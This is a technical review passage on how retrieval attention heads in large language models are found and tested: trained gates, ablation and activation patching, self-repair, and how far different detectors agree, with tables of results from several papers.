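Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LycheeDecode* that training gates on passkeys gave LongBench scores 1 to 2 points higher than training them on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. This held for all three kinds of gates they tried. They removed questions that the model could answer without the text, so the gap is unlikely to be because HotpotQA didn't require retrieval. They suggest that HotpotQA's short answers provide too few tokens to train on, whereas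 ten passkeys provide 320 words per text.

The number of heads a model needs also depends on the task. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the smallest cache with which Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its normal performance. With PruLong, the model needed 37% of the full cache for answering questions from passages, 46% for recall and 93% for travel planning. These figures average cache use over the whole run, so they are not exact shares of heads. A set of heads that seems complete when tested on passkey retrieval could therefore be far too small for travel planning.

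### Gates that end up open or closed

In *DuoAttention*, the model trains with partly open gates but runs with each gate either fully open or fully closed. Bhaskar et al. and Lin et al. both criticize this mismatch, which also caused the wrong choice in the example with two redundant heads.

PruLong reduces the mismatch by sampling open and closed gates during training. It also sets a target for the share of streaming heads and adjusts the penalty until the gates meet it. At 70% streaming heads, the gates trained for that share performed best on many tasks. This suggests a head's importance depends on which other heads keep the distant context, so the best small set of heads isn't simply the top of a single ranking.

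Lin and colleagues draw each gate value from a distribution called HardKuma. They sample a number between 0 and 1, stretch the range beyond both ends, and clip the result back to between 0 and 1, so many samples are exactly 0 or 1. After training, they count a head as a retrieval head if its expected gate value is above 0.5. A penalty that adjusts during training keeps the number of retrieval heads near a target of 32.

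When both were trained on passkeys, HardKuma gates scored 33.07 on eight LongBench tasks, and ordinary gates like those in *DuoAttention* scored 32.06. The mismatch therefore lowered the score by at most about one point in this test, so PruLong's much larger advantage on recall probably has other causes as well.

Lin and colleagues select slightly different heads from those in *DuoAttention* because their restricted heads don't use streaming attention. Each retrieval head picks out the tokens it attends to most and passes the list to the head with the same number in the next layer, which can attend to those tokens even if they are far away. A restricted head passes the list on unchanged. A high gate value therefore means that a head has to search the text for itself, but a head with a low value may still read distant text.

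### The effect of the window and the penalty

When streaming heads can attend to a longer stretch of recent text, fewer heads need the whole context. Lin and colleagues ran *DuoAttention* on a long-context version of Llama-3-8B, which has 256 KV heads. They varied the number of retrieval heads and the limit on tokens available to the other heads. The scores are averages over the same eight LongBench tasks, on which full attention scored 32.33.

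| KV heads with full attention | 1,024 tokens for the rest | 4,096 tokens for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.79 | 25.41 |
| 64 | 25.66 | 29.15 |

Giving the streaming heads four times as many tokens helped about as much as doubling the number of retrieval heads. So the number of retrieval heads a model appears to need depends partly on how far back the streaming heads can attend.

For Mistral-7B, Xiao and colleagues found little benefit from keeping more than the first 16 tokens and the latest 64 once the gates had been trained. But they tested this on passkeys and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with short prompts. Neither test requires much text from a few hundred tokens back.

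Gate values depend on the weight of the L1 penalty. In the simplified example, doubling the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 would lower the gate for a head with c = 0.05 from 0.5 to 0. The effect of a given weight also depends on whether the loss terms are summed or averaged. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 0.05 by the average of 12 gate values instead of their sum, which makes the penalty on each gate 12 times weaker. It also averages the squared differences in the distillation loss. A gate value of 0.6 in its models therefore can't be compared with 0.6 in Llama, though the ranking within each model is still meaningful.

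### Gates for reasoning

Passkey gates can miss heads that matter when a model writes a long chain of reasoning. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduce RLKV, which uses the same kind of gate and an L1 penalty but replaces the distillation loss with reinforcement learning. The model writes four solutions to each math problem, and training adjusts only the gates to make correct solutions more likely. RLKV can therefore detect small errors that build up over a long solution, which a loss computed on prewritten answers would miss.

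Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of gates on LongReason, a set of reasoning questions with inputs of about 64,000 tokens. They used a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 49.25 with full attention.

| Share of KV heads restricted | *DuoAttention* gates | RLKV gates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48.75 | 52.50 |
| 60% | 35.25 | 45.25 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 15.00 |

The RLKV gates did better on LongReason even though their training used solutions of at most 8,000 tokens. This means that the passkey gates had given low values to some heads that the model needed for these questions. The RLKV gates may not be better at finding heads that retrieve, because LongReason requires reasoning as well as retrieval.

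Training gates this way is less stable. As the gates close, the model solves fewer problems and the reward becomes less informative, but the penalty keeps closing them until the model fails completely. Du and colleagues prevent this by weakening the penalty when performance drops and removing it when performance falls below a set level. They also train only on problems the model could solve at the start. Of the penalty weights they tried, 0.001 worked best, while 0.005 closed too many gates and 0.0002 closed too few.

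Window size affects accuracy here too. With 80% of KV heads restricted, the Llama model solved 40.6% of the problems in a math test when those heads kept 80 tokens, and 64.6% when they kept 320. With full attention, it solved 80.8%.

### Reusing the gate values

*ZigZagAttention* (Liu, Zhang and Song, 2025) uses the gate values from *DuoAttention* but requires all the heads in a layer to be of the same type, because running two types of attention in one layer slows the model down. It chooses the assignment of layers that changes the original selection with the smallest total penalty. Restricting a head that the original selection kept at full attention adds its gate value to the penalty, while restoring full attention to a streaming head subtracts a small fraction of its gate value.

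With half of Llama-3-8B restricted, their version averaged 38.44 on LongBench, compared with 39.45 for *DuoAttention* and 39.78 for full attention. It generated text up to 37% faster. The extra loss is small for such a crude constraint, probably because a budget of 50% leaves room for many heads that these tasks don't need. But the loss was larger on some tasks, such as 2WikiMQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. There the score fell from 29.9 with *DuoAttention* to 23.6.

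Shen and colleagues use gates only to rank heads, then set the cutoff based on accuracy. They study hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent layers that compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. In small test models, they found that the recurrent layers tend to learn retrieval first, which leaves little training pressure on the attention layers to learn it. Freezing the recurrent layers early in training lets the attention layers start learning retrieval first.

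Shen and colleagues trained one 510-million-parameter model in this way and another in the usual way, each with 12 KV heads. They switched the heads to streaming attention step by step, starting with those with the lowest gate values, and asked the models to retrieve 640 passkeys at each step. Accuracy dropped sharply in the first model only when they restricted the last three heads, and in the second only when they restricted the last one.

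This count is based on the model's behavior instead of a chosen share, though three is approximate because the researchers tested eight and ten restricted heads but not nine. The accuracy measure also considers only the first token of each answer. That token depends on finding the right passkey, but the measure could miss a head that helps only with the remaining words. In a hybrid model, a head may also seem dispensable because a recurrent layer retrieves the same information.

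## What happens when the chosen heads are disabled

Ablation removes a head's contribution, whereas a gate only restricts which tokens the head can attend to. Researchers can find retrieval heads by disabling each head in turn and ranking them by how much the model's performance drops. Most studies of retrieval heads use ablation as a check instead, choosing a set of heads with some other score and then disabling the whole set to test whether performance depends on them.

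Finding heads by ablation takes a separate run through the test data for each head, which means 1,024 runs for Llama-3.1-8B. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used this method to search three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that matter to simple tasks such as clock arithmetic. Quirke set each head's output to zero in turn, measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, and subtracted the largest fall that disabling the same head caused on any other kind of task. Without that subtraction, a head that every task depends on would rank high for all of them.

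Copying scores and disabling tests can rank heads differently. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) connected part of Gemma 4 31B to a simulated robot task and zeroed the 32 heads of one layer, one at a time. Zeroing a head that strongly copies words in English text did the fourth most damage, but across the layer, zeroing heads with higher copying scores tended to do less damage. The task involved no text, so this is weak evidence about retrieval, but it shows why a head's score should be checked by disabling the head.

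### Ways to disable a head

The simplest method, zeroing, sets the head's output to zero. Papers on retrieval heads often call this masking, although masking can also mean hiding some tokens from a head, as streaming attention does. A head may never output zero in normal use, so zeroing it can give later layers a state that did not occur in training.

Zeroing also tends to shrink the residual stream. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its size, so if the stream shrinks, everything left in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that when nothing else in the model reacts, the correct token's logit changes by

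(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct contribution)

where S′ is the factor after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.306, or about −0.11. The ablation shows only a third of what the head contributed, although no other component has changed.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. When they zeroed the head, the ratio was above 1 on every one of these tokens.

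Mean replacement is gentler. It replaces the head's output with its average over a batch of inputs, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that depends on the input. But if every prompt in the batch contains the same needle, the average still carries information about the needle.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on one unrelated input. This keeps the output realistic, but the result depends on which input the researchers draw. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts because the result varied so much from one prompt to the next.

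These methods also remove different amounts of the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares a component's activity on two inputs with opposite answers. It places any replacement value on a scale where 1 is the original activity, 0 is halfway between the two, and −1 is the activity for the opposite answer. The table applies this scale to an invented neuron and two pairs of statements, each pair consisting of a true and a false version. The neuron is ablated while the model reads the true version.

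| Value put into the neuron | Pair 1 (6 if true, 2 if false) | Pair 2 (2 if true, −2 if false) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −2 | 0 |
| Average of all four values (2) | −1 | 1 |

Zeroing removes the signal exactly in pair 2, but in pair 1 it pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. Mean replacement turns "true" into "false" in pair 1 and has no effect in pair 2. Averaging such results over many prompts mixes weak and strong interventions. Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested this on judgments of whether statements are true, but the arithmetic applies to any component whose activity differs between two inputs.

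The timing of the disabling also matters. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes models that work through a long text item by item while keeping count. The researchers zeroed heads from the moment of retrieval to the end of the reply. With 64 chosen heads disabled, a Qwen model still found the next item in at least 9 of 10 cases but got every final count wrong. With random heads disabled instead, it got 86.7% of the counts right. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't show that retrieval failed.

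### What activation patching adds

With activation patching, researchers can either insert activity from another prompt and see whether the answer changes, or disable a head and then restore its original activity at chosen positions to see where the model depends on it.

Quirke's work on clock arithmetic shows that these two tests can give very different results. Disabling five selected heads in a Qwen model lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, but restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. One possible interpretation is that the head signals whether to add or subtract.

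When Quirke then moved the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But it rose more, by 1.338, when the activity came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target. The head was carrying general information about the prompt, not the choice of operation. Restoring a retrieval head's output likewise shows that the model needs the output in that prompt, but not that the output contains the retrieved fact. To show that, researchers would have to move the output into a prompt with a different fact and get the first fact as the answer.

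### Disabling the copy-paste heads

Wu and colleagues tested the heads they had chosen on needle tests that they had not used for detection. They disabled the heads in order of copy-paste score, highest first, and compared the results with disabling the same number of random heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with the top 20 heads disabled and 94.7 with 20 random heads disabled. With about 50 of the top heads disabled, or roughly 5% of all heads, all three models tested (Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral 8x7B) scored below 50.

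The model's errors changed as the researchers disabled more heads. At first it left out details, such as mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park. This typically began once the heads with scores above 0.4 were disabled, of which Llama-2-7B-80K has about ten. With more heads disabled, the model increasingly made up whole answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the errors came in this order because each head holds a piece of the needle, so the weaker heads can still recover part of it. In a third kind of error, the model copied the wrong passage. This happened even with no heads disabled, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place.

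Disabling retrieval heads hurts question answering as well as needle retrieval. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from recent news articles, so that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 couldn't already know the answers. They scored the model's answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads disabled and 32.3 with 100 disabled. With the same numbers of random heads disabled, it scored 56.7 and 55.4, about the same as the intact model.

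The same model then took three tests that depend less on long texts: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The model either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first.

| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads disabled | 100 retrieval heads disabled | 50 random heads disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
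|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, written steps | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, written steps | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, written steps | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning depends on retrieval heads, because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. In one answer, the model with these heads disabled left out the shoes when adding up a shopping bill. If they are right, heads detected using texts of up to 50,000 tokens also help solve problems only a few dozen words long.

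MMLU gives the clearest evidence that disabling retrieval heads hurts written reasoning more than immediate answers. With the heads disabled, accuracy barely drops when the model answers immediately but falls to chance when it writes out its steps. GSM8K can't show this contrast because even the intact model solves almost no problems without written steps, so its accuracy there has little room to fall. On MuSiQue, the differences are small and don't follow a clear pattern.

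Disabling random heads also lowered scores a lot here. On GSM8K with written steps, disabling 100 random heads lowered the score by 24 points, more than half of the 43 points lost with 100 retrieval heads. On MMLU with written steps, the scores after disabling 100 heads of each kind differ by only 4.5 points. A long chain of steps seems fragile in general, perhaps because an error at any step can spoil the answer. So written reasoning does depend on retrieval heads, at least in mathematics, but less than the raw drops suggest.

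### Random heads from the same layers

A random set drawn from the whole model may contain mostly heads from less important layers, which would make any detector that picks heads from more important layers look better than it is. In *HeadMem*, Ma and colleagues control for this. For each head they selected by attention from the question to the answer, they drew another head at random from the same layer. They zeroed each set at every position, both while the model read the text and while it answered, and asked 160 questions, none from the detection data, about texts of 32,000 tokens.

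| Model | Heads disabled | Intact | Selected heads disabled | Random heads disabled, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 (52.6–85.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 (37.8–70.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 (52.8–71.2) |

Disabling the selected heads hurts performance far more than disabling typical random heads from the same layers. But with 64 heads disabled, the random sets also lower Llama's score by about 34 points at the median, to 48.2, compared with 7.1 for the selected heads. Only the gap between 48.2 and 7.1 is specific to the selection, because disabling a typical set of 64 heads from those layers would cause the rest of the drop.

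The effect of disabling 16 random heads in Llama varies surprisingly widely. Three of the 23 random sets did at least as much damage as the selected heads. Ma and colleagues traced this to heads 9 and 11 in layer 8. The five most harmful random sets were the only ones that contained one of these heads.

| Disabled in Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5 |
| Layer 8, head 9 | 65.5 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 72.2 |
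| Any of six other heads from the random sets, one at a time | 81.7–83.4 |
| The five worst random sets, without their critical head | 69.0–86.1 |

Disabling head 9 alone lowers the score by 17 points, more than half of the 28 points lost when all 16 selected heads are disabled. The result for head 11 isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Heads 9 and 11 don't account for the whole effect, since disabling two of the five sets still lowers the score by more than 10 points when these heads are excluded from the sets.

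Neither head is among the 16 selected, so a detector based on attention from the question to the answer can miss a head that is critical to the model's performance. The heads might prepare information that retrieval heads use later, as previous-token heads do for induction heads, or they might do something that every task requires. All the test questions call for retrieval, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

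The result also shows that using only one random set is risky. About one set in five contained a critical head, and a researcher who drew one of the three worst would have concluded that the selected heads were no more important than random ones.

### Company filings

A set of heads that matters on one benchmark may not matter on another, but when Anand and colleagues tested three models on eight tasks of extracting facts from company filings, disabling the heads chosen for one task broadly hurt the others too. They also tested whether the same groups of heads did the most damage in each model when disabled, and whether the same tasks suffered most. They compared each pair of models using R², the share of the variation in one model that the other predicts. R² was only 0.02 to 0.15 for the groups of heads, after adjusting for the number of heads disabled, and 0.18 to 0.59 for the tasks.

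So if disabling the heads selected for one task does especially heavy damage in one model, we can infer little about the heads selected for the same task in another. But a task that collapses in one model is fairly likely to collapse in another. Anand and colleagues conclude that the models extract facts with different sets of heads but have the same weak points. Task difficulty could explain part of the agreement, because a task that a model can barely do will collapse after almost any damage. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only eight tasks.

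Patching gave a clearer result. Restoring the original output of the selected heads recovered much, and sometimes nearly all, of the answer's lost log-probability. Patching the lowest-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected heads carry information about the answer. Some of the recovery is expected, since the patch restores what the ablation removed. By Quirke's standard, the recovery shows that the model needs these heads to answer the particular question, but not that their output contains the answer.

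### When other components make up for a missing head

A model may normally rely on a head and still perform well when that head is disabled. *Interpretability in the Wild* gives an early example from GPT-2 small, which has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads do most of the work of copying "Mary". When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

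When part of a model is disabled, later parts can compensate, which is now called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. After they disabled one attention layer, a slightly later layer contributed much more to the answer. They compared this to the Hydra, which grows new heads when it loses one. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

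Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is disabled, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

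Part of the effect comes from the rescaling described above, which by a rough estimate offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution. Another part comes from later components that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If the head is disabled, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Some attention heads work like this neuron. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two of them account for 39% of the self-repair in the GPT-2 example.

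Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the model isn't reacting to damage. In their account, the components that seem to compensate always counteract the signal in proportion to its strength, and ablation only removes the signal they counteract. They weakened the signal in steps and found that the responses of 68 out of 81 downstream components changed linearly with its strength, with no sudden switch when it disappeared. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda do. But both figures come from true-or-false judgments and from components chosen because they write words related to truth, so the two studies may describe different cases. In the GPT-2 example, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also responded linearly.

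Under both accounts, a small drop doesn't show that a head is unimportant. It is less clear how serious this problem is for retrieval heads. Rushing and Nanda remark informally that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If copying heads are similar, testing them one at a time might work fairly well.

The effect of disabling the chosen heads seems to depend on the model. In the counting experiments from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, disabling a single head left a Gemma model with 1 correct next item out of 10. The Qwen model's accuracy dropped below 9 out of 10 only after more than 64 heads were disabled. Testing one head at a time would find the head in Gemma but probably find nothing in Qwen.

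### Effects that do not add up

Disabling a set of heads together can cause more or less damage than the sum of the damage from disabling each head alone.

| Arrangement | One head disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads copy the same word | No loss | Answer lost |
| One head finds the passage and the other copies from it | Answer lost | Answer lost |

As in the earlier gate example, testing one head at a time misses both heads in the first row. In the second row, it finds both heads, but adding their effects counts the same lost answer twice. Ahmad and colleagues saw an effect like the one in the first row in models where two neurons carry most of the signal. When they weakened both neurons slightly, the downstream components responded more than the sum of their responses to weakening each neuron alone.

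There are too many combinations of heads to test them all, so Quirke tried two compromises. One was to test all 31 combinations of five chosen heads, which showed that some tasks depend mainly on one head and others on several together. The other was to zero 32 random heads at a time, in 256 different selections, and estimate each head's effect statistically. This found some of the dominant heads but not all of the groups, which is understandable because it assumes that the heads' effects simply add together.

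### Comparing detectors fairly

A comparison of two detectors should disable the same number of heads for each, because disabling more heads does more damage regardless of what those heads do. Testing several numbers helps, since two sets of heads can look equally good if disabling either one reduces the score to zero. Using the same number across models isn't always fair. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found that the top 30 heads cover a different share of each model's retrieval heads. Altering parts of these heads at first had no effect in some models, but it affected all five when done to half of each model's detected heads.

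Two detectors rarely choose heads from the same layers, so when *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve* reports that masking 32 question-attention heads hurts more than masking 32 copy-paste heads, part of the gap could come from which layers the heads are in. The remedy is to give each set its own random controls from the same layers and compare only the damage beyond those controls, as *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) does for models that process sound and video. In Ma and colleagues' test of 16 heads in Llama, this extra damage was 21 of the 28 points. Several random sets are necessary because one that happens to include a critical head can do unusually large damage.

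The test questions should be new, and preferably of a different kind from those used for detection. Wu and colleagues tested with new needles, which rules out heads that respond only to particular words. But copy-paste heads may still have an advantage on a test that rewards copying, as a detector trained on passkeys does when tested on passkeys.

Tasks that need no retrieval show whether disabling the heads harms retrieval specifically. Gema and colleagues measure this as the relative drop in retrieval score minus the relative drop in score on questions the model can answer from memory. If the retrieval score falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the memory score from 0.60 to 0.57, the result is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. The tasks without retrieval should also require answers about as long as those in the retrieval tasks. Otherwise, general damage that appears only in long answers could be mistaken for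 a loss of retrieval, as Wu and colleagues' results for written reasoning suggest.

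## How far the methods pick the same heads

Disabling either of two sets of heads can reduce a model's performance by the same amount even if the sets share no heads, as long as the model depends on both. To find out whether two methods pick the same heads, researchers have to compare the lists themselves or the full rankings behind them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the number of heads that two top-k sets share. If each method picked k of a model's N heads at random, the sets would share k²/N heads on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share one head, and two sets of 64 would share four.

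Detectors can easily exceed this chance level because retrieval heads cluster in certain layers. Suppose two methods each picked 32 heads at random from the same eight of Llama's 32 layers. Those eight layers hold 256 heads, so the two sets would share four heads on average, even though neither method could distinguish between heads in the same layer.

Jaccard similarity is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 64 heads that share half their heads have a similarity of only 0.33, because 32 heads are on both lists and 96 are on at least one.

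Jaccard similarity also can't be high when one list is much longer than the other. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) compares the heads that retrieve at a single step of the reply with a fixed list of k retrieval heads, and finds that the similarity falls as k rises from 20 to 100. The similarity can fall this way even if every head that retrieves at that step is on the fixed list. With five such heads, it is 0.25 for a list of 20 and 0.05 for a list of 100.

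Spearman correlation uses all the heads. Each score ranks them from 1 to N, and d is the difference between a head's two ranks. Without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Every head counts equally, and most heads do not retrieve, so the correlation says little about the top of the list. Two invented cases with 1,024 heads show how far apart the measures can be.

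| How the two rankings differ | Shared heads in the top 16 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1–16 and heads 17–32 swap places | 0 | Above 0.9999 |
| Same top 32, all other heads in random order | 16 | About 0.09 |

The lists of 64 heads that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B changed by about a fifth when they used the same method with new questions. Two different scoring methods that shared 50 of their 64 heads would therefore agree about as well as one could hope.

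### Copy-paste and question-attention heads in Llama

Zhang and colleagues compared their question-attention heads with copy-paste heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The two top-32 sets share 8 heads and the two top-64 sets share 32, both eight times the number expected by chance. Random sets of 32 would share eight or more heads less than once in 100,000 tries, so the two methods clearly detect something in common. But the overlap is far smaller than the overlap produced by resampling the questions, so sampling noise can't explain most of the disagreement.

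The two lists overlap more when they are longer. The top 32 heads on each list have 8 in common, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of heads have distinct roles. The top 64 have 32 in common, and 24 of these rank between 33 and 64 on at least one list. Much of the difference between the top-32 lists therefore comes from how the methods order heads that both place in the top 64.

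It is not known how much of the disagreement comes from the score and how much from the data. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the two on passage ranking, but not on which heads are listed.

### Published comparisons

*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) introduces another score based on the question's attention. The score rises with attention to the relevant document and falls with attention to competing documents, so a head that attends to every plausible document scores poorly. The table lists the overlaps for this score alongside the other published figures. Ranges in the table cover several comparisons or models, and the chance levels assume that heads are drawn from the whole model.

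| What is compared | Model | k | Agreement | By chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste and question attention | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8 | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Copy-paste and question attention | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Copy-paste and contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0 | 0.06 | *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* |
| Copy-paste and contrastive | Mistral-7B | 8 | 2 | 0.06 | *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* |
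| Question attention and contrastive | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 3 | 0.06 | *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* |
| Question attention and contrastive | Mistral-7B | 8 | 2 | 0.06 | *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* |
| Logit contribution and activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2 | 0.09 | Gema and colleagues |
| Logit contribution and activation patching | Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 3 | 0.13 | Gema and colleagues |
| Induction and question attention | Llama-3.1-8B | All heads | ρ = 0.70 | 0 | Ma and colleagues |
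| Induction and question attention | Mistral-7B | All heads | ρ = 0.45 | 0 | Ma and colleagues |
| Induction and question attention | Qwen2.5-7B | All heads | ρ = 0.28 | 0 | Ma and colleagues |
| Question attention, new questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 51–53 | 4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Question attention, new questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 50–57 | 5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Contrastive, new questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 7.3 on average | 0.06 | *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* |
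| Question attention, spoken and displayed numbers | Eight audio-visual models | Top 5% | 69–83% | 5% | *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* |

The contrastive and question-attention scores share only two or three of their top eight heads, although both start from the same attention weights. Some of this disagreement may matter little in practice. In Llama, ranking documents with contrastive heads gives an average of 52.1 on the BEIR search tasks, compared with 51.3 for question-attention heads. The difference is larger in Mistral, where contrastive heads average 50.9 and question-attention heads 48.9.

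A strict cutoff can also separate heads that are nearly interchangeable. When *Contrastive Retrieval Heads* repeats its detection with new questions, the two lists differ by one head on average. The eighth and ninth heads have almost the same score, and the head that drops out correlates at 0.80 with its replacement across questions. Such near-ties can explain one missing head in eight, but are unlikely to explain five or six.

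The methods also pick heads at different depths of the model. Ranking with contrastive heads works almost as well without the last half of the layers in Mistral and Llama. Ranking with question-attention or copy-paste heads holds up only until the last 30% to 40% of the layers are removed, probably because these methods pick some heads in the additional layers lost when removing half.

### Small changes to the copy test

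Two scores can disagree this much even when both aim to measure copying. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* detects heads by their most-attended token in a single pass. As a check, it supplies the correct answer and computes a stricter score from the attention between the answer's tokens and the needle. The Jaccard similarity of the two lists of heads is 0.22 in a Qwen model and 0.47 in an OLMo model. If the lists are the same length, they share 36% of their heads in Qwen and 64% in OLMo. Over all of OLMo's heads, the Spearman correlation between the two scores is 0.54.

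The paper's main measurement still had the same direction in both models with either list. A finding about a group of heads can hold even when many of the heads in the group change, but a claim about one particular head would be much less secure. Researchers who adapt the copy test also can't assume they have found the same heads as Wu and colleagues.

*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) compares copy-paste heads with "OCR heads", which read text inside images. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the two groups have a Jaccard similarity of 0.347 at a threshold of 0.1, which the paper considers low enough to call them clearly distinct. This figure alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since two lists of equal length with that similarity would share about half their heads. The scores of the strongest heads are stronger evidence of a difference. On questions about text in images, the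 top ten OCR heads have an average copy-paste score of 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the top ten copy-paste heads.

### Induction and question attention

In *HeadMem*, Ma and colleagues correlate induction scores with their version of the question-attention score, which uses the question without the text. They measure induction on eight sequences of 200 random tokens, each shown twice. The correlation is 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.45 in Mistral-7B and 0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

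Random variation between questions explains little of the gap in Llama. When Ma and colleagues measured attention to the answer on new questions, it correlated with the original detection score at 0.98 in Llama, 0.80 in Mistral and 0.75 in Qwen. In all three models, the question-attention rankings from different questions agree with each other considerably more than they agree with the induction ranking.

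The 16 heads that Ma and colleagues select in Llama have an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. As a group they resemble induction heads, but with that average at most 10 of them can reach 0.3, the threshold that *What Survives the Reset* uses, so an induction test with that threshold would miss at least six.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation is positive but misleading, because the 16 selected heads have a lower average induction score than the other heads (0.009 against 0.039). They behave like echo heads, with an average echo score of 0.153, against 0.018 for the other heads. A search for induction heads would therefore probably miss most of the heads that Ma and colleagues select in this model, but one that also included echo heads, as in *RazorAttention*, could find them.

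A rule that works in Llama may therefore fail in Qwen. The relation might also be weaker for the original question-attention score, which is computed with the question and the text together, but Ma and colleagues don't test it.

### Logit contribution and activation patching

Gema and colleagues compare the ten heads that score highest on LOCOS with the ten that rank highest under activation patching. The lists share two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

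Two shared heads is about 20 times the number expected by chance across all of Qwen3-8B, but both lists come mainly from late layers. The last six layers hold 192 heads, and two random sets of ten from those would share 0.5 heads on average, and two or more about 9% of the time. The agreement in Qwen is therefore only weak evidence that the methods pick the same individual heads rather than just the same part of the model.

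In Gemma-3-12B, the patching heads lie in layers 35 to 45, while the LOCOS heads range from layer 0 to layer 47, so the two lists overlap only partly in depth. Gema and colleagues suggest that the scores capture different aspects of retrieval. They used the same benchmark for both methods, so a difference in data is unlikely to explain why the lists differ.

In Qwen3-8B, none of the question-attention heads that Ye and colleagues use are among the top ten LOCOS heads, because they lie at least nine layers lower.

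### One score on different data

Lists of heads made with the same score on different data usually agree much better than lists made with different scores. The contrastive score picks at least six of the same eight heads whether the questions come from general web searches, biomedicine, science, finance or fact-checking. Agreement falls when the data break a score's assumptions, as NoLiMa does for the copy test.

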